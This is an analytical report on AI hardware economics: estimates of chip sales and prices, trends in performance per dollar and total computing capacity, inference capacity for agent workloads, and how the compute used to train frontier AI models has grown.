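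## Chip sales, prices paid and total computing capacity

Sales figures show which chips people buy, and adding them up shows how much computing capacity exists. But most companies do not publish how many AI chips they sell, so analysts have to estimate the number.

### How Epoch AI estimates chip sales

Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, and its executives indicate roughly which chips earned it. Epoch AI assigns part of the revenue to each chip and divides by an estimated average price:

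units sold = revenue × the chip's share of revenue / average price

From February 2024 to January 2025, for example, this revenue was $102.3 billion. If 80% of it came from the H100 and the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and these chips sold for an average of $28,200 each, Nvidia sold about 2.9 million of them. The full model also accounts for software revenue and changes in the mix of chips. Epoch AI's sales table lists about 2.7 million for calendar year 2024.

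The average price is the least reliable input. Reported prices for an H100 ranged from $20,000 to $40,000, and it was often unclear whether they included part of the server. An error in the price changes the estimated number of chips but not the amount spent, which comes from Nvidia's accounts. If the assumed price is 10% too high, the estimates of units, capacity and performance per dollar are all about 9% too low. Growth rates are unaffected if the error is the same percentage every year, but they are distorted if it differs between chip generations.

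Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation, called Hopper, and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. These differences partly cancel in total capacity. A Blackwell chip can do about as much 8-bit computing as 2.5 H100s, so Huang's figures imply 11.6 million H100-equivalents and the model's imply 10.7 million, which is 8% lower. Because the model's figure for Blackwell, the later generation, is lower than Huang's, capacity sold may have grown slightly faster than the model implies.

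There is less evidence for other companies. Google buys its own AI chips, called TPUs, through the chip designer Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by dividing its estimate of Google's total payments to Broadcom by a price per chip, which it calculates from the cost of parts and Broadcom's margin. Amazon has disclosed sales volumes for its Trainium2 chip, and the figures for Huawei come from outside analysts. Revisions can be large. In January 2026 the sales table listed 125,000 Trainium2 chips for the first quarter of 2024, but the spending figures that Epoch AI published in August imply only about 15,000.

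### Performance per dollar of the chips people bought

The August 2026 study by Epoch AI combines these sales with prices for 24 chips over 12 quarters, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter it calculates

performance per dollar = total performance of the chips sold / total price of the chips sold

Each chip therefore counts in proportion to the money spent on it. If customers spend $3 on chips that give one unit of performance per dollar and $1 on chips that give five, they get 8 units for $4, an average of 2 units per dollar.

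The study defines performance as peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the number format, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the number of bits has the same measured performance. Prices are in 2025 dollars. Without the inflation adjustment, growth would be 45% a year instead of 49%.

The trend of 49% a year combines 6% annual growth until mid-2024 with roughly a doubling every year after that. The table shows what changed, with performance per dollar given relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. The GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell chips in systems that also contain Nvidia's own CPUs, and the H20 is a weakened Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to meet US rules on exports to China.

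| Chip | Performance per dollar, latest quarter of sales | Share of spending, second quarter of 2024 | Share of spending, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.32 | 10% | – |
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 70% | 1% |
| GB200 | 1.76 | – | 26% |
| GB300 | 2.33 | – | 53% |
| Trainium2 | 4.38 | under 1% | 2% |
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | – | 3% |
| All others | 2.42 | 19% | 15% |

Average performance per dollar rose from 0.98 to 2.3 between those two quarters, mainly because buyers switched from Hopper to Blackwell. The H100's performance per dollar rose only 25% from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, or 8% a year, because of modest price cuts and inflation. A matched-model index that followed only the H100 would have missed most of the improvement, just as the official index for Intel's processors did.

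Export rules account for part of the flat period. The H20, a chip designed to comply with those rules, went on sale in early 2024 and gives about a third of an H100's performance per dollar. Without it, average performance per dollar in the second quarter of 2024 would have been 8% higher. Growth since the start of 2023, comparing only the first and last quarters, would have been about 12% a year instead of 5%.

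These twelve quarters include only one change of chip generation, so the 49% estimate depends heavily on when that change happened. The published 90% interval of 36% to 66% probably understates this uncertainty, because it treats the quarters as independent even though neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips.

### A check over nine years

A comparison over a longer period gives almost the same rate. Adjusted for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, and it has about 200 times the performance. That is 37 times as much performance per dollar in about nine years, or growth of 49% a year.

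The match is less reassuring than it looks, because the 200-fold gain includes the introduction of tensor cores. Nvidia introduced them the year after the P100 came out, and they made its next data-centre chip about six times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. That step accounts for a third of the gain on a log scale, and the sales data from 2023 to 2025 contain no comparable jump.

The GB300's rating also seems to depend on its 4-bit speed. The sales table, which compares chips at 8 bits, counts a B300 as 2.5 H100s, the same as a B200, but the prices and values in the August study imply that a GB300 counts as about 3.9. This is probably because the B300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, which leaves a gain of about 50% after the adjustment for bits. Rating the GB300 at 8 bits would lower the nine-year gain to about 24-fold, or 42% a year, and the trend since 2023 to about 40% a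 year. The higher figures are right for buyers whose models work well at 4 bits.

### Limits of the price data

The study prices each chip at what its main owner pays. For Nvidia's chips, that includes a gross margin of around 75%, so production costs are about a quarter of the price. Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners much smaller margins, which makes their chips look like much better value than they would to an outside buyer. If Google sold the TPU v6e at Nvidia's margin, the chip's price would be four times as high and its performance per dollar would fall from 5.9 to 1.5, below the GB200's.

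This affects the trend as well as the comparison between companies. Moving 10% of all spending from the GB300 to the TPU v6e would raise the average at the end of 2025 by about 15%, even if no chip improved. Google and Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers, who presumably pay more than Google does, but the data do not yet include these sales.

Similarly, if Nvidia's margin fell from 75% to 50%, prices would halve and performance per dollar would double, so price-performance depends on competition as well as engineering.

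The study also uses one price for each chip, except for the H100 and H200, whose price it lowers from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. It leaves out later discounts on other chips, and this omission would make growth look slower than it was. Prices are particularly uncertain in markets such as China, where export rules restrict sales.

### Purchase prices and rents

Many AI developers rent chips instead of buying them. OpenAI, for example, uses data centres owned by Microsoft and Oracle, and Anthropic uses some owned by Amazon. For these companies, rental prices matter more than purchase prices, and the two can move in opposite directions.

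Rents for H100s rose about 30% between November 2025 and spring 2026. The chips were no faster, so a dollar of rent bought 23% less computing. If computing per dollar grows 49% a year, that cancels about eight months of progress. Meanwhile, a GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar of purchase price as an H100.

The increase in H100 rental prices suggests that new chips were scarce. If buyers could have bought as many GB300s as they wanted, H100 owners would have struggled to raise prices, because a rival could have supplied the same performance with 43% of the investment. This fits the finding in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

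Rents can also change a lot while chip prices stay the same. An H100 bought for $26,000 and used for four years costs 74 cents an hour. The rest of the rent covers electricity, buildings, networking, idle time and profit, and the profit rises when capacity is short.

Supply continued to grow during 2026. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in its third fiscal quarter, double the previous quarter's total. Additional supply lowers rents only if it grows faster than demand, so renters may not pay less even when new chips are better value. A forecast of how much compute a developer can afford should use rents if the developer rents, and should allow for years when compute becomes more expensive.

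### Growth in the capacity sold each quarter

The capacity sold in a quarter is the money spent multiplied by the performance per dollar. The August study's figures allow the two to be separated. The table gives the growth factors per year, with the last one converted from a nine-month period.

| Period | Capacity sold | Spending | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 to first quarter of 2024 | 6.1× | 5.9× | 1.03× |
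| First quarter of 2024 to first quarter of 2025 | 3.2× | 1.9× | 1.7× |
| First to fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.7× | 1.6× | 1.6× |

Total computing capacity surged in 2023 almost entirely because spending did, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth in spending then slowed sharply. Growth in capacity also slowed, even though hardware progress sped up, with performance per dollar rising much faster than before.

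The estimates of sixfold growth in 2023 and 2.5-fold growth a year since come from Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). Epoch AI's earlier fit to data from 2022 onward gave 3.3× a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. The results are compatible, because one year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5× averages 3.3× a year, even though growth was faster than that in 2023 and has been slower since.

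The earlier fit may also be slightly too high because its coverage changed. Data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start in 2024, so their chips enter the total all at once. In Epoch AI's table, companies without earlier data account for a quarter of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI expected the effect to be minimal because it put their share of chips at less than 10% in early 2024. From the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, sales grew 7.9-fold with these companies included and 5.9-fold with only Nvidia and Google. The later correction to Amazon's figures reduces the problem.

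### Has growth slowed further since 2024?

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, find some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but they say it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The last two rows of the table above show growth slowing from 3.2× to 2.7× a year, though each row is based on only two quarters.

With so few quarters, a test could easily miss a large change. If growth fell from 3.0× a year over five quarters to 2.1× over the next five, comparing the two slopes would detect the slowdown only about half the time. This assumes that sales scatter by 10% around the trend and that the errors are independent.

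A lull between chip generations is a plausible explanation. While customers switch to a new generation, the capacity sold can grow faster than the number of chips, because each new chip is more powerful than the one it replaces. Once the switch is complete, capacity sold can grow only as fast as the number of chips, and some customers may delay orders until the next generation arrives. Average performance per dollar rose only about 2% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, after rising 16% the quarter before. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, by the time its fiscal quarter ended in July 2026, although it has since begun shipping the chips.

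If the slowdown is only a lull, growth should recover in 2027 as Rubin sales build up. A slowdown that lasts well into the Rubin generation would more likely be due to slower growth in spending or manufacturing.

Google's chips follow a different schedule from Nvidia's, which can smooth out the total. In the quarter when the combined computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled, the number of chips rose by about 65%, so roughly three-quarters of the growth on a log scale came from more chips and the rest from more powerful ones. The increase of about a million H100-equivalents is large even compared with the roughly 4 million that all the companies in the August study sold in the last quarter of 2025.

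### The largest machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. According to Epoch AI's summary, the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5× a year, while their hardware costs and power needs doubled every year. On these rounded figures, performance per dollar and per watt each improved by only about 25% a year, so most of the growth came from building bigger machines.

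The computing capacity of the largest data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024 (3.3× a year), according to Epoch AI. Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, was the largest that month, with 80,000 H100-equivalents, and Meta's Prometheus was the largest in May 2026, with 760,000.

This does not establish that the growth of the largest machines has sped up. The data centre trend covers less than two years and a handful of record-holders, so the start date matters. Growth to May 2026 is 3.5× a year measured from Papillion and 3.2× measured from Colossus 1, which took the record three weeks later with 100,000. The two series also count different things, because a site can hold several separate systems and its chips need not all work on one task.

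Current plans would fall behind the trend of doubling every seven months. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, while continuing the trend from the May 2026 record would give about 5 million. Companies may still announce or enlarge other sites by then, but they may also finish the planned ones late.

At the end of 2025, the largest site had a capacity of 470,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts that total above 15 million, measured by peak 8-bit speed. A company can therefore spend several years expanding its largest site much faster than world capacity grows, by putting more of its chips in one place.

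### Stock and flow

Quarterly sales are a flow, while the world's total capacity is a stock. The stock grows by

growth factor of the stock = 1 + capacity sold during the year / stock at the start of the year

if no chips leave service. Epoch AI makes this simplification because retirements probably have little effect on the total. At growth of 2.6× a year, chips more than four years old make up only about 2% of the stock, so removing all of them would hardly change it.

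If sales grow at a constant percentage rate, the stock of computing capacity eventually grows at the same rate. When growth in sales changes, growth in the stock follows with a delay. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity sold in 2025 was 2.7 times that sold in 2024, while the stock tripled. The stock grew faster because it was still small compared with sales. Tripling means that sales in 2025 were twice the stock at the start of the year. Since those sales were also 2.7 times the sales of 2024, about three-quarters of the capacity that existed at the end of 2024 had been sold in 2024.

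Total computing capacity also lags behind sales when sales speed up. In an older Epoch AI series, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew 2.3× a year from 2019 to 2024. It grew only 1.9-fold between early 2023 and early 2024, while quarterly sales grew sixfold, because the total already included several years of older chips. The series probably exaggerates this lag, since it implies about 0.9 million Hopper chips by early 2024, compared with about 1.5 million in the newer sales data.

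Estimates of total computing capacity include chips that have been sold but are still waiting for a building or a power connection. If that wait gets longer, usable capacity will grow more slowly than estimated capacity. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. An individual company's capacity can grow faster than the total. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, as its electrical power capacity tripled each year and its chips became more efficient.

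### Capacity for running AI agents

The growth of the stock also depends on how one measures a chip's performance. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by the same quarter of 2025. Their combined peak speed at 8 bits grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity for inference (running trained models) grew 4.6-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1.

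The second figure uses the Inference Performance Index, which *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced to account for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the assumed workload in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Each request comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier text, for which the chip has already stored the intermediate results, and adds about 1,000 new tokens.

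Such work puts heavy demands on memory, because the chip must store results for every user and read them again for each new token. A chip with more memory can hold more requests at once, and faster memory and connections let it process them sooner. Shorter number formats also help by making the stored results smaller.

On this index, a GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200, although it is only about 2.5 times as fast at 8 bits. A GB300 costs about $43,000 and an H200 about $26,000, so the GB300 offers nearly 5 times as much inference capacity per dollar, but only 1.5 times as much 8-bit speed. A company that runs agents with long contexts therefore gained far more from Blackwell than the price-performance trend suggests. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's capacity on the index, compared with 50% of the world's peak speed.

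The index estimates what the hardware could do and leaves out differences in software. When Epoch AI checked it with a real AI model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. If software for new chips is less mature than software for old ones, real capacity has grown less than 4.6-fold.

The stock's 4.6-fold growth is also unlikely to last, because chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier. The stock grew faster than the additions because Blackwell chips already made up 60% of spending in the second quarter of 2025, when most of the stock was still older chips that score poorly on the index.

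For a rough projection, set the stock in mid-2025 at 100. A year later it was 460, so customers had added 360. If they add 3.3 times as much the next year, about 1,190, the stock reaches 1,650, or 3.6 times its previous level. If additions grow 3.3-fold again the year after, the stock grows 3.4-fold. In this example, the stock's growth slows even though additions keep growing at the same rate.

Growth in the capacity added each year may slow as well. In the index, the VR200, a Rubin-generation chip, has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, a much smaller gain than the eightfold one from the H200 to the GB300. If Nvidia's customers switched completely from the GB300 to the VR200 in one year, they would have to buy 1.5 times as many chips as the year before to keep the capacity they add growing 3.3-fold a year.

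## Estimates of the compute used to train AI models

AI companies divide their chips between serving users, running experiments and training new models. Training compute usually means only the compute used in the final run that produces a released model. Few developers publish the figure, so most of what people know about its growth comes from outside estimates.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

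One method counts the operations. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. To process one token of text, an ordinary network does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes another 4 FLOP for each, which gives

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so the run took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so estimates of their training compute count only those active parameters.

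The other method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, rated speed and utilisation (the share of that speed they achieve). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its model database, gives the example of an OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. At 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Utilisation in large runs is typically 30–50%, so a wrong guess usually changes the estimate by less than a factor of two. An unknown number format can cause a larger error, which for MedBERT, a medical language model, could be a factor of four.

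The two methods agree well when developers publish enough detail to use both. AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning popular in 2012, went through 1.2 million images 90 times, with 0.75 billion multiply-and-add operations per image. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards. Both methods give about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) lists both results for five networks, and they differ by 7% to about 40%. OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two or three for all its estimates.

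Epoch AI labels its estimates of training compute "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with 90% intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 respectively in either direction. It counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so the growth it measures in training compute includes the speed gained by using lower-precision arithmetic.

### Estimates for models with few published details

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI did not publish the number of chips or the training time, so the estimate relies on secondhand reports, and Epoch AI classes it as speculative. Its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is also speculative, and is based largely on how much bigger the model probably was than earlier ones.

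When even such reports are missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the model's score. This assumes that the model's developer gets about as much performance from each operation as other developers do. If the developer has a more efficient training method, its model will score higher at the same compute and the estimate will be too high. The estimates could therefore hide a slowdown in the growth of training compute if more efficient training made that slowdown possible.

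Errors in individual compute estimates have little effect on growth rates measured over a long period, but a large effect on those measured over two years. Growth from AlexNet to GPT-4 averages about 5.4× a year, and if the GPT-4 figure is wrong by a factor of three, the average is still between 4.8× and 5.9×. If training compute actually grows 5× a year and an analyst compares two models released two years apart, each with a "confident" estimate, the 90% range for measured growth would be 2.3× to 11× a year. With two "speculative" estimates, it would run from a fall of more than half each year to growth of 57× a year.

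### From *AI and Compute* to the three eras

*AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, covered 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5× a year. An earlier wording, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave 3.5 months, or 10.8× a year. Compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that plays the board game Go.

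Amodei and Hernandez attributed this growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight graphics processors, and the large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Spending was much easier to increase tenfold when it started from so few chips. By 2018 the hardware for the largest runs cost several million dollars, though OpenAI still thought the trend could continue for several more years.

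OpenAI's trend in the compute used for the largest training runs did not continue after 2018. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted about ten doublings between 2015 and 2018 and less than one in the next three years. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

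Both the rapid growth and the standstill depend on AlphaGo Zero, which is the last point of one trend and the first of the other. It was unusual because most of its compute went into playing games to generate training data. Without it, the two periods look much more alike. *AI and Compute*, a later report by Lohn and Musser with the same title as OpenAI's, notes that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a landmark model of 2012. If these are GPT-3 and AlexNet, growth averaged just under 6× a year. Lohn and Musser thought a slowdown might already have begun, and growth had indeed slowed relative to 11.5× a year.

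*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 study by Jaime Sevilla and co-authors, used a much larger sample of 121 systems dating back to 1952.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) | 1.5× |
| 2010–2022, regular models | 72 | 5.7 (4.3–9.0) | 4.3× |
| Late 2015–2022, very large models | 16 | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) | 2.3× |

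Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as computers' performance per dollar, which Nordhaus found had risen by an average of 57% a year since the war. Researchers therefore probably spent roughly the same amount on each system, in real terms, for half a century. After 2010, compute grew far faster than hardware improved, which was possible only because budgets rose. There are only 19 early data points, but the acceleration is too large to be an artefact of the small sample. OpenAI had found a similar contrast when it extended its own data back to 1959, with compute doubling about every two years before 2012.

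The evidence for the third row is much weaker. Sevilla and co-authors chose the very large models by intuition and found a statistical threshold to justify the choice afterwards. They warn that this group's slower growth might be noise.

### How the choice of models changes the answer

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 notable models from 2010 to May 2024. A model counts as notable if it is highly cited, set a record on a recognised benchmark, is historically important or has many users. In the table, "ten largest" means models that were among the ten with the most training compute when they came out.

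| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | 2020–2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

Training compute grew fastest for language models because they started far behind the largest training runs, which in 2017 were for other kinds of AI, such as game-playing systems. Once language models became popular, developers scaled them up until they caught up with the frontier around 2020. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the frontier itself. A forecast that extended the 9.5× rate would have wrongly assumed that the catching up would continue.

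Estimating growth from only a few models is even riskier. OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone give growth of 10.9× a year, with an interval of 4.0× to 62.6×, while all of the company's top models give 5.3×. The estimate also depends on how "frontier" is defined. Epoch AI previously used models that were well above the average of their time, which gives 3.7× a year on the same data instead of 5.3×. But growth stays between 5.2× and 5.4× a year for any size of leading group from the top 5 models to the top 20.

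Epoch AI summarised all this as growth of 4× to 5× a year. To test that range, it started from GPT-3 and projected the compute of two later models. Growth of 4× a year would put the largest training run at 1 × 10^25 FLOP when GPT-4 came out and 4 × 10^25 when Google's Gemini Ultra came out in December 2023. Growth of 5× a year would put it at 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. The estimates of the compute actually used, 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, fall between these projections.

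This is a check on the summary, not a successful forecast, because the data behind the summary included both models. Someone working in June 2020 would have found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× a year for the ten largest. Those rates imply between about 2 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP for December 2023.

### How the start date creates or removes acceleration

The two 2020 rates also changed in opposite directions when Epoch AI added the next four years of data. Growth for all notable models rose from 3.2× to 4.1× a year, which looks like acceleration, while growth for the ten largest fell from 6.9× to 5.3× a year, which looks like a slowdown. Both rates come from the same database and use the same cut-off date.

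Changing the first year of the data has an equally large effect.

| First year | Models | Apparent change in growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | milestone systems | speeds up around 2010, from 1.5× to about 4× a year |
| 2010 | all notable models | no clear change |
| 2010 | ten largest | slows around 2018, to 4.2× a year |
| 2015 | record-holders, up to 2021 | almost stops in 2018 |
| 2017 | ten largest language models | slows around 2020, to 5.0× a year |

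For the training compute of all notable models, a single exponential scores slightly better than one with a breakpoint, so there is no good evidence of a change in the growth rate since 2010. When Epoch AI fitted a breakpoint anyway, the interval for recent growth ran from 3.9× to more than 100,000× a year. The implausible upper end probably comes from samples in which the break fell so late that the second slope covered only a few months. Even so, Epoch AI could not rule out a real acceleration.

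The 2018 slowdown among the ten largest models is better supported. A trend with a breakpoint fits better than a single exponential by 21 points on the Bayesian information criterion, even without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. The slowdown is therefore fairly clear, but the growth rate after it is uncertain. The estimate is 4.2× a year without those two systems and 3.3× with them. If the fit allows a sudden jump at the break, the estimate is 4.4× or 4.8×, depending on whether they are included.

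Epoch AI tentatively suggests that training compute grew so fast before 2018 because early experiments were small compared with the hardware researchers could already get. Developers could scale up quickly by using more of existing clusters, until training runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and required large dedicated clusters. If so, the fast growth was a one-time catch-up, like that of language models before 2020.

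### The current estimate

Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of the five largest language models at each date has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, or a doubling time of 4.6 to 6 months. Its older figure of 4.2× a year for 2018–2024 covers ten models at a time and includes every kind of AI, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that growth has sped up.

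The compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,700-fold between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Grok 4 in July 2025, or 4.3× a year. Epoch AI's trend line for the top five models rises about 10,000-fold over the same period. The difference is probably due in part to GPT-3 being far ahead of most other language models in 2020. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimated that training compute for all notable models had grown 4.4× a year since 2010, close to the 4.1× estimated in 2024.

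*Slowdown After 2028* separately calculates growth in the speed of training systems, rather than in the compute used to train individual models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips. The frontier models of early 2025 used about 100,000 H100s, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. The combined speed of the chips in a frontier training system therefore rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55× a year. Training compute can grow faster than that only if runs also get longer or use their chips more efficiently.

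### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

To find out what drives the growth in training compute, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the length of the training run and the speed of each chip. It used 63 models from 2018 onward that were among the ten largest when they were released.

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
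| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | – |

The growth rates of the three factors multiply to 3.65× a year, which leaves a factor of 1.14 a year unexplained. This gap comes mainly from incomplete records. A model with a known chip type but an unknown running time affects one trend and not the others, so the three trends describe slightly different sets of models. When Epoch AI multiplied the three factors for each model with all three on record, the product grew 4.27× a year. Utilisation also rose slightly, but that product does not include it, so the rise is not the main cause of the gap.

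Even the estimate that chip speed grows 1.41× a year includes the gain from shorter number formats. The estimate rises to 1.6× if the data begin in 2017, before most developers had tensor cores.

Training runs cost more when they use more chips or last longer. Together, these two factors raise the number of chip-hours in a frontier run by 2.6× a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown at nearly that rate, 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. This suggests that the price of an hour on a frontier chip stayed roughly constant while the chips got faster.

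Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training language models has grown 3.5× a year since 2020. Compute grew 5× a year, so each dollar bought about 43% more compute every year, close to the 49% improvement in chips' performance per dollar since 2023. On these figures, higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth in training compute, measured on a log scale. The share is 61% if we instead use the 2.4× figure for cost growth and compute growth of 4.2× a year. Better hardware contributed at most about two-fifths of the growth by either calculation.

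### Did growth slow in 2025 and 2026?

Up to mid-2025, the largest known training runs show little sign of a slowdown. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 had 28 months earlier, or 4× growth a year. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, although another year of 5× growth would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July of that year. Such a run may have taken place without outsiders knowing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that data on closed models are limited after early 2025.

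There is too little data to tell statistically whether growth in training compute is speeding up or slowing down. When Epoch AI estimated growth for notable models between February 2022 and May 2024, the 90% interval was 1.5× to 11.8× a year. The period since early 2025 is shorter, and the compute estimates for it are less reliable.

However, growth in training compute did slow for the best-performing models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of under 1.6× a year, while the trend of 5× a year would have produced a 56-fold increase. The 5× trend held only because developers also trained some much bigger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, that were not clearly better than the competition.

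OpenAI had historically used about 100 times as much compute to train each whole-numbered generation of GPT as it had for the one before. But Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. The exact figures are unknown.

The reason was a change in how developers train models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then improves its behaviour, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that led to success. Until 2024, pre-training typically used about 100 times as much compute as post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason step by step then made extra post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, with this extra post-training, a developer could cut pre-training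 tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched for $22 million.

Epoch AI argues that applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, experiments and training tasks than OpenAI had while competitors were catching up.

When developers switch from scaling up pre-training to scaling up post-training, total compute can stay almost flat for a while and then jump. Suppose pre-training uses 100 units and post-training uses 1, and post-training grows tenfold every four months, which is one estimate cited by Epoch AI. The total rises from 101 to 110 after four months, 200 after eight and 1,100 after a year. Post-training soon becomes so large that it can grow only as fast as the whole compute budget. For this reason, Epoch AI expected the slowdown to end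 and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but outsiders would need details of its training to test the forecast.

Which compute to count has also become less clear. If a company uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, the small model's total could reasonably include the compute used to train the large one. GPT-5 might then look less like a reversal.

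Hardware may have held back the biggest runs in 2025. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that critics declared the end of larger pre-training before the new data centres were ready. According to the article, only xAI's Colossus was thought to be big enough on its own for a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's, and other companies would have had to link several sites. This limit had eased by the end of the year. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took, a total of 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is nearly three times the estimate for Grok 4.

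AI laboratories' total compute kept growing quickly. OpenAI's rose from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At 40% utilisation, 1.7 million H100s could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, so a three-month training run the size of Grok 4's would need a tenth of them. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research and development compute for experiments rather than final training runs.

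In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users, a larger share than the year before, so the compute available for research and training grew more slowly than its total compute. Spending on research and training compute still rose 80%, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. GPT-5 may therefore have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

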